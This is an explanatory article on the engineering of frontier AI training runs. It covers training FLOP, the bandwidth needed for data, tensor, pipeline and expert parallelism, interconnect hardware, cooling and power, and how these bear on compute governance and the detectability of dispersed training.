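# Interconnect Bandwidth and Co-located Accelerators in Frontier AI Training

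## What training a large model involves, and what can be copied afterwards

Companies train frontier models, the most capable AI models, on thousands of specialised chips that work on a single job for weeks or months. These chips, called accelerators, are built for the arithmetic of neural networks; the best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Throughout the job, they exchange results over the interconnect, the links and switches between them. They need fast links, which is a large part of why companies house them together in a few very large buildings that use a lot of power. The finished model, however, is a file, and anybody who has it can send a copy over an ordinary internet connection.

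The difference between training a model and copying it matters to policy because big clusters of chips are easier to find than files. Compute governance, which regulates AI by tracking or limiting chips and large training runs, is based on the assumption that large runs need large sites. Whether they do is mostly an engineering question.

### From text to weights

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, and each connection between units has a strength, which is a number called a weight or parameter. The largest version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion. The weights start out random, so the network's output is meaningless at first. Training adjusts the weights to find values that produce better output.

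Most of that search has traditionally happened in pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, describes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, with English tokens averaging 3.94 characters. At every position in a text, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. It is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Developers average the loss over very many tokens and try to reduce that average.

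The training software calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. The result is the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next change to every weight. It has one entry per weight, so a full gradient for DeepSeek-V3 is a list of 671 billion numbers. The length of that list causes much of the communication problem.

The training software processes a batch of tokens and then updates the weights once, which is called a step. Meta used batches of 16 million tokens for most of its run. DeepSeek raised its batch to 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 63 million tokens, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A single chip would take too long to process that much text, so several complete copies of the model, called replicas, each process a share of the batch. In synchronous training, all replicas combine their gradients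 at every step to keep their weights identical. Otherwise, each replica would diverge as it fitted its own share of the data.

Pretraining produces a base model that can continue text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then adapts it to follow instructions, reason through problems or use tools. For DeepSeek-V3, post-training took 5,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip working for one hour), compared with 2.664 million for pretraining. That ratio is a poor guide to newer models, because recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Pretraining still takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the same report. The need for fast links is best documented for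 this stage.

### The cost in arithmetic

The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it performs. One such operation is a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb that the field still uses. To process one token, the model multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes about 2 operations per weight. Working backwards through the network to obtain the gradient takes about twice as much again, so 4 more. Hence

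training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta states the same figure, but this is weak confirmation because Meta may well have used the same rule.

Meta's Llama Team measured about 400 trillion useful operations per second on each chip when 16,384 Nvidia H100s worked together. At that speed, the whole training run, on the order of 10²⁵ operations, would take one chip about 3,000 years and the full cluster about 67 days. These times are calculated and assume no interruptions. Training such a model on a handful of chips is therefore not realistic.

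Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly but slowly as computation grows. With the other choices made well, ten times the FLOP lowers the loss by only about 11 percent (calculated from their fitted exponent of 0.05), so developers who want a noticeably better model by this route have to multiply the size of the run. Meta used similar curves to plan Llama 3. It fitted them to small runs of up to 10²² FLOP and used them to estimate that a model of 402 billion parameters would best suit its compute budget.

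The rule needs one correction for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V3, each token uses 37 billion of the 671 billion weights. The convention is to count only these active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026) does in its estimates for open models. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the run then comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama 3's total. Counting all 671 billion would overstate the figure eighteenfold. Using fewer weights per token reduces only the arithmetic. Copying the model still means moving all 671 billion weights, and replicas that synchronise in the plain way still have to exchange a gradient for each of them.

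### Copying and training over the same line

Two properties of a link determine how long an exchange takes. Bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second. Network engineers measure it in bits, while file sizes are usually given in bytes of 8 bits, so a 400 Gbit/s link carries 50 gigabytes per second. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, whatever its size. The chips in Meta's cluster had 400 Gbit/s links with latency of at most tens of microseconds. Latency matters most when chips exchange many small messages and wait for each one. It is negligible for a transfer that lasts hours or days, so the comparison below uses only bandwidth.

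The 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3, stored at 2 bytes each, make a file of 1.34 terabytes. A household line that uploads at 60 Mbit/s, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses as a typical consumer figure, sends 7.5 megabytes per second and would take about two days to copy the file. One of Meta's 400 Gbit/s links is about 6,700 times faster and would take 27 seconds.

Suppose a participant in a synchronous training run has to use the same line. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long the communication alone would take. Training on DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches of 63 million, takes about 235,000 updates. At each update the participant sends its gradient and receives the combined result, so the full list of 671 billion 32-bit numbers crosses the line twice. This takes about 8 days per update, or roughly 5,000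 years for the whole run.

| | Copying the weights | Synchronous training |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to move | 671 billion | 671 billion |
| Bits per number | 16 | 32 |
| Crossings of the line | 1 | 2 per update |
| Time at 60 Mbit/s | about 2 days | about 8 days per update |
| Repetitions | 1 | about 235,000 |
| Total | about 2 days | about 5,000 years |

The two totals differ by a factor of nearly a million, almost entirely because training repeats the update so many times. A single update moves only four times as many bits as copying the model. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips finished pretraining in under two months, which works out to about one update every 20 seconds.

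The conclusion holds for Llama 3 as well as DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3 has fewer weights, so each exchange would take 5 days instead of 8, but its batches were smaller and it needed about four times as many updates. The same calculation gives about 13,000 years (arithmetic). Using 60 Mbit/s for both directions somewhat overstates the time, because many household lines download faster than they upload, but even half of DeepSeek-V3's 5,000 years would be far too long to be practical.

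In another respect the estimate is optimistic, because it leaves out the computation. Each participant in this method holds a complete copy of the model, and the weights alone would fill the memory of 17 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each (arithmetic). Anyone with that much hardware would probably not use a household connection. The 5,000-year figure is therefore better read as an illustration of how much traffic plain synchronous training creates than as a forecast for any real project.

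The comparison does show that a network connection can be fast enough to distribute a finished model but far too slow to train it in the ordinary way. Controls on training therefore do little about a model whose weights are already in circulation. DeepSeek and Meta have both published weights for download, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing such open-weight models, points out that nobody can recall them after release. The recipient still needs chips to run or adapt the copy, though far fewer than the original training took.

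Training over long distances may still be feasible despite this comparison. Communication time is inversely proportional to bandwidth, so a 60 Gbit/s line, which a company could plausibly lease, would cut the 5,000 years to about five. Larger batches also reduce communication because they require fewer updates, at least up to the critical batch size, beyond which more data per step brings sharply diminishing returns. Participants can send fewer bits per number. They can also take many steps alone before combining results, which cuts traffic by a factor of hundreds but somewhat reduces quality. Epoch AI's 5,000-year estimate is for the naive method, and most of its article discusses better ones.

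### Impossible, inefficient, detectable

Discussions of dispersed training tend to run three claims together, and a figure like 5,000 years makes that easy to do.

Epoch AI judges it technically feasible to train a frontier model on chips scattered over many places with ordinary connections between them. It bases this on what known techniques could do in combination, and concedes that many of them have yet to be proven at scale or together. The 5,000-year figure applies only to the naive method, which could not produce such a model in any useful time, whatever the chips' owner was willing to pay. Whether dispersed training would work at frontier scale is still an open question, but there are enough partial solutions that calling it impossible seems too strong.

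A weaker claim is that dispersed training is inefficient. The owner of the scattered chips would need more computation or more time, or would get a worse model for the same money. How much this matters depends on who is training the model. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford to build more efficient data centres. A government that wanted to evade a treaty might accept a degree of inefficiency that no company would. Epoch also doubts that the volunteer and start-up networks that do train this way will gather frontier amounts of computation this decade, but the limit there is how many chips they can attract, and it would apply even if their methods did not reduce model quality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* seems more positive, saying that decentralised training, along with cheaper ways of passing on one model's abilities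 to another, has made many AI projects less dependent on large centralised infrastructure. Both assessments can be right, because most of those projects are much smaller than a frontier run.

The claim that matters most to a regulator is that someone outside the project could detect a large training run. Bandwidth affects this only indirectly. If the chips have to be close together because of the links between them, they need a conspicuous building and electricity supply. Epoch AI considers computation easy to track as long as it sits in a few massive data centres, or in a larger number of big ones joined by dedicated fibre. But a run may be harder to detect if its owner accepts lower efficiency in order to spread the chips out. Dispersal does not guarantee secrecy either, because several of the existing networks that train over the internet recruit participants in public. Single-site runs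 are also not always enormous. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, an eighth of the number Meta used for Llama 3.

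## How one training run is divided among thousands of chips

A model the size of Llama 3 does not fit on one chip, so developers have to divide its training among many. How they divide it determines how much data the chips exchange and how often they have to wait for each other. There are four main methods, and large runs combine several. Some create traffic that ordinary data-centre networks can handle well, while tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers, needs the fastest links.

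### Memory

A chip calculates with numbers held in its own memory, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. The weights are only a small part of what has to fit. Training also needs an optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change to the weights. The simplest optimiser moves each weight slightly against its gradient. Adam, the most common optimiser for large models, also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its past gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to set the size of the change. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) itemises the memory this takes when chips calculate with 16-bit numbers but keep 32-bit copies for accuracy.

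| Kept for each weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The weight, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Its gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| A 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| Running average of gradients | 4 |
| Running average of squared gradients | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Engineers still use this count of 16 bytes per weight, for instance in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). A model with 405 billion weights needs about 6.5 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 81 H100s. The trained weights alone, at 2 bytes each, take up an eighth of that.

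The total leaves out activations, which can take up more memory than everything in the table. These are the intermediate results each layer produces on the way forward, and the chip needs them again on the way back to calculate the gradient. For a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, trained on batches of 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens, Rajbhandari and colleagues put the activations at 60 GB, compared with 24 GB for the table's 16 bytes per weight. Software can discard most activations and recompute them when needed, which cuts the 60 GB to 8 GB but adds about a third to the computation.

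### Data parallelism and the all-reduce

Data parallelism divides the batch among replicas. An operation called an all-reduce then sums their gradients and gives each replica the result.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, derive the least traffic an all-reduce can cause. Suppose *N* chips hold one number each and all of them need the total. Each message carries one number, the sum of whatever its sender has collected so far. No chip can know the total until the contributions of the other *N* − 1 chips have reached it, directly or through others, which takes at least *N* − 1 messages. At that point only one chip has the total, and each of the remaining *N* − 1 must receive at least one more message. The minimum is therefore 2(*N* − 1) messages, and the average chip receives

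2(*N* − 1)/*N* numbers for each number summed.

Real systems reach this minimum by processing a long list of numbers in two stages. They divide the list into *N* parts and assign one to each chip. In the reduce-scatter stage, the chips pass partial sums around until each has the finished sum for its part. In the all-gather stage, they pass the finished parts around until every chip has the full list. With four chips and a list of 1,000 numbers, each chip receives 750 numbers in each stage, or 1,500 in all. With 128 chips, each receives 1,984. The total never reaches 2,000 however many chips take part, so the traffic per chip depends almost entirely on the length of the list. Switches that do some of the adding can roughly halve this traffic.

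In plain data parallelism, the replicas of a model combine their gradients once per step. With *N* replicas of a model with *P* weights, each replica receives 2*P*(*N* − 1)/*N* numbers per step, or just under 2*P*, no matter how many tokens it has processed. Most of this exchange need not delay the chips, because the backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first, and the chips can start sending those while they calculate the rest.

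Plain data parallelism does not reduce the memory each chip needs, because every replica stores everything in the table above. Rajbhandari and colleagues reduced this duplication by updating the weights between the two stages of the all-reduce. After the reduce-scatter, each chip has the final gradient for its own part of the weights. It can update that part itself, so no other chip needs the optimiser's numbers for it. The all-gather then distributes updated weights instead of gradients, and the number of values exchanged stays the same. For a model of 7.5 billion weights on 64 chips, this cuts the memory needed per chip from 120 GB to 31 GB. Splitting the gradients as well cuts it to 17 GB.

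The weights can also be split, which leaves 1.9 GB per chip. Each chip then has to fetch every layer's weights when it needs them, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, which increases traffic by half.

Even with memory solved this way, batch size limits how far data parallelism can go. Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* that Meta's batch of 16 million tokens consisted of 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Meta had 16,384 chips, or eight for every sequence. A much larger batch would have run into the critical batch size, so several chips had to work on the same sequence at once.

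### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer. The network represents each token as a list of numbers whose length is the model's width, which is 16,384 in the largest Llama 3 model. A layer multiplies that list by large tables of weights. If eight chips each hold an eighth of the tables, each can do an eighth of the multiplication, but it gets only a partial sum. The chips then need an all-reduce to add their partial sums together into the full result.

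This all-reduce is much more disruptive than the one for gradients because the result is the input to the next calculation. The chips have nothing to do until it arrives. It also happens far more often. Each layer of a Transformer, the standard design for language models, has an attention block, which mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Each block needs one all-reduce on the way forward and one on the way back, which makes four per layer. Every all-reduce covers a full list of numbers for each token, so a chip receives

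8 × (*N* − 1)/*N* × layers × tokens × width

numbers per step, where *N* is now the number of chips that share a layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph have a 4 in place of the 8 because their simplified model merges the two blocks. Recomputing activations adds another two all-reduces per layer and raises the 8 to 12, which is one reason why Meta took trouble to avoid it.

This formula includes the number of tokens but not the number of weights. Doubling the batch therefore doubles tensor-parallel traffic along with the useful work, while gradient traffic stays the same. Larger batches do not reduce tensor-parallel traffic relative to computation, and neither does combining gradients less often. Wider layers do, because arithmetic per token grows with the square of the width, while traffic per token grows only in proportion to the width.

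### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers. The chips in the first stage hold some of the layers and pass their output to the second stage, which holds the next ones. During the backward pass, gradients travel in the opposite direction. The traffic at each boundary is one list of 16,384 numbers per token in each direction, sent from one chip to another rather than among a group. Tensor parallelism moves several times that amount in every layer.

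The main cost is idle time. A stage cannot start until the previous one has delivered, so if the whole batch went through in one piece, only one stage would be working at any moment. Developers therefore divide the batch into *m* microbatches that follow each other through the pipeline. With *N* stages, the last stage waits *N* − 1 turns for its first microbatch and then works for *m* turns, and the backward pass is the same in reverse. The idle share of the time is

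(*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1 + *m*).

With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, this is 15/31, so the chips would be idle almost half the time. More microbatches would help, but they require either a larger batch or smaller microbatches, which the chips process less efficiently. Alternatively, each chip can hold several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block, so that every microbatch passes through each chip several times, more briefly each time. With eight passes, the *m* in the formula becomes 8*m* and the idle share falls to about 10 percent, but the chips must make eight times as many hand-overs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also describe a newer schedule that eliminates the idle time by postponing the part of the backward calculation that no other stage is waiting for, though it needs about twice as much memory.

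Meta used 16 stages and gave each chip about eight separate layers. Chu and colleagues report that idle time equaled 12 percent of working time when each replica had 16 sequences per step, and 5 percent when it had 32. This helps explain why adding chips without enlarging the batch speeds up training less than proportionally. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, each replica's share fell from 32 sequences to 16, and each chip's useful speed dropped from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second.

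The pipeline influenced the design of the model. Besides its layers, the first stage stores the table that turns tokens into numbers, and the last stage calculates probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Meta removed one layer from each to even out the load, so Llama 3 has 126 layers instead of 128. In a test on a smaller version, this made training 6.5 percent faster.

### Expert parallelism

Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 can also be divided by placing a layer's experts on different chips. *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink* (2026) describes the procedure. Each chip starts with its own tokens, and a small component called the router picks several experts for each token. In the dispatch step, the chips send each token to the chips that hold its experts. In the combine step, the experts' results return to the token's original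 chip, which adds them up using weights set by the router. In this all-to-all exchange, any chip may have to send data to any other, and the amounts keep changing because they depend on the router's choices. The paper covers running trained models, but training uses the same two steps and repeats them in reverse during the backward pass.

*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) points out that the volume of expert-parallel traffic depends on the number of tokens, not the number of experts. Developers can therefore make a model larger by adding experts without increasing this traffic, provided each token is still sent to the same number of experts. Attention blocks have no experts, so expert parallelism always has to be combined with another form of parallelism.

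If *N* chips share a layer and the router sends each token to *k* experts, expert parallelism moves *k*/*N* times as much data as tensor parallelism would for the same feed-forward block. This calculation assumes that the router spreads tokens evenly and that each expert gets a separate message. With eight chips and eight experts per token, the two methods move the same amount of data.

### The layout of Llama 3.1 405B

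Meta published enough detail about how it trained Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the Llama 3 models, to calculate the traffic between chips. The layout is from 2024, but the same calculation applies to newer runs.

Meta used tensor parallelism across the eight chips in each server and pipeline parallelism across groups of 16 servers. Each replica therefore occupied 128 chips, and the 128 replicas used 16,384 chips in total. Each chip held about 3.2 billion weights, which at 16 bytes each would have taken up 51 of its 80 GB before any activations. Meta spread the optimiser's numbers across the replicas as described above, which reduced the memory they took up on each chip from 38 GB to 0.3 GB.

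A step took about 6 seconds. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a batch of 16.8 million tokens requires 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16,384 chips running at 400 trillion operations per second each complete in 6.2 seconds. NVIDIA counts slightly more operations per sequence in a benchmarking guide for the same model, which would make the step 6.8 seconds.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* states that the replicas summed their gradients in 32-bit numbers. Each chip received 12.6 GB of gradients, which is 3.2 billion numbers minus the 1/128 it already had. It then received the updated weights as 16-bit numbers, which added 6.3 GB and brought the total to about 19 GB per step.

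**Tensor parallelism.** Each replica processed 131,072 tokens per step, and most chips held part of each of eight layers. The formula gives 8 × 7/8 × 8 × 131,072 × 16,384, or 120 billion numbers, which take up 240 GB at 2 bytes each.

In pipeline parallelism, each of the eight chips in a server can send an eighth of the output to its counterpart in the next server. With about eight visits in each direction, a chip receives around 9 GB.

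Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, put an H100's link speed at 900 GB/s within a server and 100 GB/s between servers. These figures combine both directions, so a chip can receive at half those rates. By comparison, a 100 Mbit/s internet line delivers 0.0125 GB/s.

| Traffic per chip per step | Volume | Within a server (450 GB/s) | Between servers (50 GB/s) | Internet line (100 Mbit/s) |
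|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 240 GB | 0.5 s | 4.8 s | 5.3 hours |
| Gradients and updated weights | 19 GB | 0.04 s | 0.4 s | 25 minutes |
| Gradients alone | 12.6 GB | 0.03 s | 0.25 s | 17 minutes |
| Pipeline | 9 GB | 0.02 s | 0.2 s | 11 minutes |

These are the shortest possible times, because real links rarely run at full rated speed, but they still show why Meta kept tensor parallelism inside the server. The chips have to wait for tensor-parallel traffic, and half a second is tolerable in a six-second step. The wait would be 4.8 seconds over the links between servers, which would lengthen the step to more than 10 seconds and reduce the cluster's output by about 40 percent. Sending the gradients over these slower links takes only 0.4 seconds, and nearly all of that can overlap with calculation.

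When Rajbhandari and colleagues split the layers of a 40-billion-weight model across two servers, each chip reached less than 5 percent of its peak speed. The exact figure does not apply to Meta's hardware, which is faster than the hardware they used in 2019. Chips lose some time waiting even within a server. In small experiments on about 2,000 chips, Chu and colleagues got about 10 percent better performance by splitting layers four ways instead of eight, which requires each chip to have spare memory. Erdil and Besiroglu say it is common practice to keep tensor parallelism within one eight-chip server, and this was also the most efficient arrangement in their simulations.

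Over an internet line, all the communication in the table would take far longer than the six-second step, even if each of the 16,384 chips had its own line. The gradient exchange would take about 240 times as long as the step, and tensor parallelism about 3,000 times. If the 128 chips of a replica shared one line, they would need more than two days to exchange gradients and weights for a single step.

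Tensor parallelism has a second problem over long distances, which is latency. A replica sends its 16 sequences through the pipeline one at a time, so each chip takes part in 16 × 8 × 4 = 512 all-reduces per step. A 20-millisecond delay on each would add about 10 seconds to the step, however much bandwidth the line had. Anyone spreading a run over several sites would therefore keep each tensor-parallel group at one site and split the run between replicas, or perhaps between pipeline stages.

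Towards the end of pretraining, Meta switched to sequences of 131,072 tokens and needed to add context parallelism, which divides a single sequence among several chips, 16 in this case. These chips have to exchange data in every attention block. Chu and colleagues measured the resulting waits at 7.6 percent of total time in runs on about 8,000 chips. Two-thirds of that was spent waiting for the slowest chip in the group, and faster links would not have reduced it, because the delay arose from some chips having more demanding stretches of text than others.

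The same dependence makes synchronous runs fragile. One slow chip can delay thousands of others, and one failed chip may force the whole job to restart. Over 54 days, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, but it still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, thanks to quick restarts and largely automatic repairs.

### How recent mixture-of-experts runs differ

*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run for a mixture-of-experts model, which, unlike Llama 3, has experts to divide among chips. The run lasted about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips, in 64 servers of eight. The model's developers cut it into eight pipeline stages, split the experts eight ways, and used data parallelism for the rest. They did not use tensor parallelism. That works out to eight servers per stage, each with a full set of that stage's experts spread over its eight chips.

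The developers did not need tensor parallelism because the B200 has more memory than older chips. The extra memory also let them cut the number of pipeline stages from 16 in the previous model to eight, which reduced idle time. That earlier run, on up to 1,536 H200 chips, also used eight-way expert parallelism and no tensor parallelism. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) reports that switching to this layout improved performance by 174 percent. It cautions that the figure should not be taken as typical of expert parallelism, because the starting point reflected the limits of one particular network. The figure does suggest how much performance can be lost when a layout does not suit the network.

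Pipeline stages are optional too. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on a model trained on H200s, advises developers to consider dropping them if the chips have plenty of memory and the batch is small. The model's mixture-of-experts successor, described in *K2-Horizon* (2026), was trained without them. Tensor and expert parallelism used the same eight chips within each server, and data parallelism spread the weights, gradients and optimiser's numbers over the remaining chips. This avoids idle pipeline stages but increases traffic between servers, because chips have to fetch weights as they compute.

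A.X K2 and K2-Horizon both keep the expert exchange inside an eight-chip server, as Llama 3 did with its tensor parallelism. This is the natural place for the exchange because the chips have to wait for their tokens to come back in every layer that has experts. DeepSeek-V3 instead spread its experts over several servers, which took a good deal of custom engineering to make efficient.

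## Links between chips, and why the chips share a building

Meta kept tensor parallelism inside a server because only the eight chips in that server had fast enough links to each other. The group of chips with such links, called the scale-up domain, has grown to 72 in NVIDIA's current systems and 9,600 in Google's. Its size depends on how far the cables can reach, which also affects how closely engineers pack the chips, how they cool them and what kind of building the chips need.

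### Links in current systems

An accelerator's fastest connection is to its own memory, which sits in the same package a few millimetres away. The next fastest is to the other chips in its scale-up domain. NVIDIA calls these links NVLink, and Google's TPUs have an equivalent called the inter-chip interconnect. Data for chips outside the domain usually travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet, the two main standards for connecting servers. Optical fibre connects one site to another.

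NVIDIA's newest system is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, which NVIDIA says is in full production. Google announced its newest training chip, the TPU 8t, in April 2026, but the Tom's Hardware article *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security* still listed it as "coming soon" in November. The table compares both with the H100. All speeds are per chip and in one direction.

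| Link | Reach | H100 | Rubin | TPU 8t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in the chip's package | millimetres | 3,350 GB/s | 19,200 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s |
| Scale-up domain | one server (H100), one rack (Rubin), 300 racks (TPU 8t) | 450 GB/s, 8 chips | 1,500 GB/s, 72 chips | 1,200 GB/s, 9,600 chips |
| Network between racks | up to 2 km | 50 GB/s | 225 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| One pair of fibres between sites, shared by 33,000 chips | up to thousands of km | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s |
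| Home internet, one line per chip | any distance | 0.0075 GB/s | 0.0075 GB/s | 0.0075 GB/s |

The link speeds that NVIDIA quotes for the H100 and Rubin cover both directions, so they are twice the one-way speeds. The TPU's one-way speed of 1,200 GB/s is based on the assumption that the 19.2 Tbit/s in ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* also covers both directions. NVIDIA's product page lists 216 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth for the whole Rubin rack, which is the basis for the table, but another NVIDIA document lists 260 TB/s.

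The longer distances come from *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026), a paper on optical components. The fibre row uses 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s per fibre pair, as assumed in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* A company can get more than 0.2 GB/s per chip by laying more pairs. The home line uses the 60 Mbit/s upload speed from the earlier copying example.

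Rubin's network connection is 4.5 times as fast as the H100's, but this has done little to reduce the need for fast links because the chips also calculate faster. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about four times the H100's 990 trillion. Per operation, Rubin therefore has about a tenth more network bandwidth than the H100 and almost a fifth less NVLink bandwidth. In 8-bit arithmetic, where Rubin's speed advantage is much larger, it has only about half the H100's network bandwidth per operation (calculated).

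### Copper cables and dense racks

A fast cable contains several lanes, each with its own stream of bits. An 800 Gbit/s cable, for example, has eight lanes of 100 Gbit/s, according to Microsoft's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure*. Electrical signals weaken as they travel along copper, and they lose more strength per metre at higher speeds, so raising the lane speed reduces the maximum length of a copper cable.

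A passive copper cable, which has no electronics in it, reaches just under one metre at 200 Gbit/s per lane, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026). Microsoft puts the limit for copper at under two metres. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026), a simulation study, assumes passive copper up to two metres, copper with built-in electronics up to five metres, and fibre beyond that. The exact limit depends on the lane speed and the cable, but passive copper at 200 Gbit/s per lane cannot cover typical distances between racks, according to *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026). Copper links of that length would need retimers, chips that restore the signal along the way, and these use power and add delay.

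Fibre reaches much further, but equipment at both ends has to turn electrical signals into light and back again. Microsoft says that optical links use far more power than copper and fail up to 100 times as often. It has a reason to stress these drawbacks, because it is developing a rival to both, but its figures can still be used to estimate roughly how much power optical links would need. Microsoft expects its technology to save up to 68 percent of the power, or more than 10 W per cable, so an ordinary optical cable must use about 15 W. A Rubin chip's NVLink traffic would fill 15 cables of 800 Gbit/s, which would take about 225 W. That works out to 9 percent of the 2.5 kW per chip that NVIDIA allows for when it plans a whole site, which would be manageable but unwelcome. The failures may be the bigger problem, because each rack would need more than 1,000 of these cables.

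NVIDIA has instead put as many chips as possible within copper's reach. Meta's racks for Llama 3 held 16 H100s in two servers, and NVLink connected only the eight chips within each server. In an NVL72 rack, it connects all 72 chips. According to Lockwood's notes on NVIDIA's hardware, one rack contains 5,000 copper cables totalling two miles, so the average cable is about 64 centimetres long. *Copper to Fiber*, by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, gives the rack's weight as 3,000 pounds (about 1.4 tonnes), including more than 100 pounds of steel that braces it against the force of plugging in all the connectors.

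Nearly all the electricity that goes into a rack comes out as heat. Singh's *Copper ran out of road* puts the Blackwell NVL72, the generation before Rubin, at 120 kW. Removing that much heat with a coolant that warms by 10 °C would take about 10 cubic metres of air per second, but only about 3 litres of water (both calculated from the 120 kW figure). This is why such racks need liquid cooling. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* describes the Vera Rubin compute trays as fully liquid-cooled. The water can enter at 45 °C, which is warm enough for outdoor air to cool it in most climates without refrigeration.

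The electricity supply has to match. NVIDIA's plan for a 100 MW site has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which works out to 180 kW per rack, including each rack's share of the site's other power use. Few buildings have the pipes, pumps and electrical cabling for even one row of such racks, so companies build data centres for the purpose or refit industrial buildings.

Large-scale training does not require racks this dense. Meta trained one of the largest models of 2024 with 16 chips per rack, which together drew about 11 kW, excluding the rest of the servers. Dense racks allow tensor or expert parallelism across more than eight chips, which makes it easier to train larger models efficiently.

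### What optical links would change

Google's TPU scale-up domains already extend beyond one rack. A TPU 8t domain has 9,600 chips in 300 racks, with 32 chips in each, according to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Slides by Jouppi and Swing (2023) show an earlier Google system with 4,096 TPUs in 64 racks, using copper links inside each rack and optical links between racks.

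Google limits the number of optical links by connecting its training chips in a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip has direct links to six neighbours and the edges wrap around to the opposite side. If the 64 chips in one of the earlier racks formed a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, three-quarters of their connections stayed inside the rack and could use copper (arithmetic). But data for a distant chip has to pass through many others. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, calculate that a message may need 16 hops to cross a torus of 1,024 chips. This has little effect on exchanges between neighbours but slows the all-to-all traffic of mixture-of-experts models. For the TPU 8i, which is mainly for running models, Google chose a different layout that needs at most seven hops.

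Other companies want optical links that use less power. Co-packaged optics converts the signal to light next to the processor, so the electrical signal travels only a very short distance. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* simulated 492 designs of this kind and found that the ones with high bandwidth made large transfers much faster. However, their higher error rates led to more error correction and retransmission, which slowed the generation of individual tokens. The simulations covered running models, but training moves data in larger blocks, so it would probably benefit more.

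Microsoft's alternative, described in *Mosaic* (2025), replaces a few very fast lanes with hundreds of slow ones, each lit by a microscopic LED. It reaches 50 metres, and Microsoft expects to commercialize the cables by late 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. NVIDIA also plans to use optical links within its scale-up domains, according to Creative Strategies.

If these products work as intended, engineers could spread a scale-up domain over a whole hall instead of packing it into one rack. Cooling would become simpler, and less specialised buildings might be suitable. The chips would still use as much electricity and give off as much heat, so the site would need nearly the same total supply. And 50 metres is far too short to connect two sites.

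### The power for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose a developer wants to use H100s to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about two and a half times the computation used to train Llama 3. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the cluster has to complete 1.16 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second.

NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100. A footnote explains that the figure is half as high without sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the weights and that developers rarely use in large training runs. This leaves 990 trillion. At 35 percent utilisation, each chip contributes 346 trillion, so

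chips = 1.16 × 10¹⁹ / (346 × 10¹²) ≈ 33,000.

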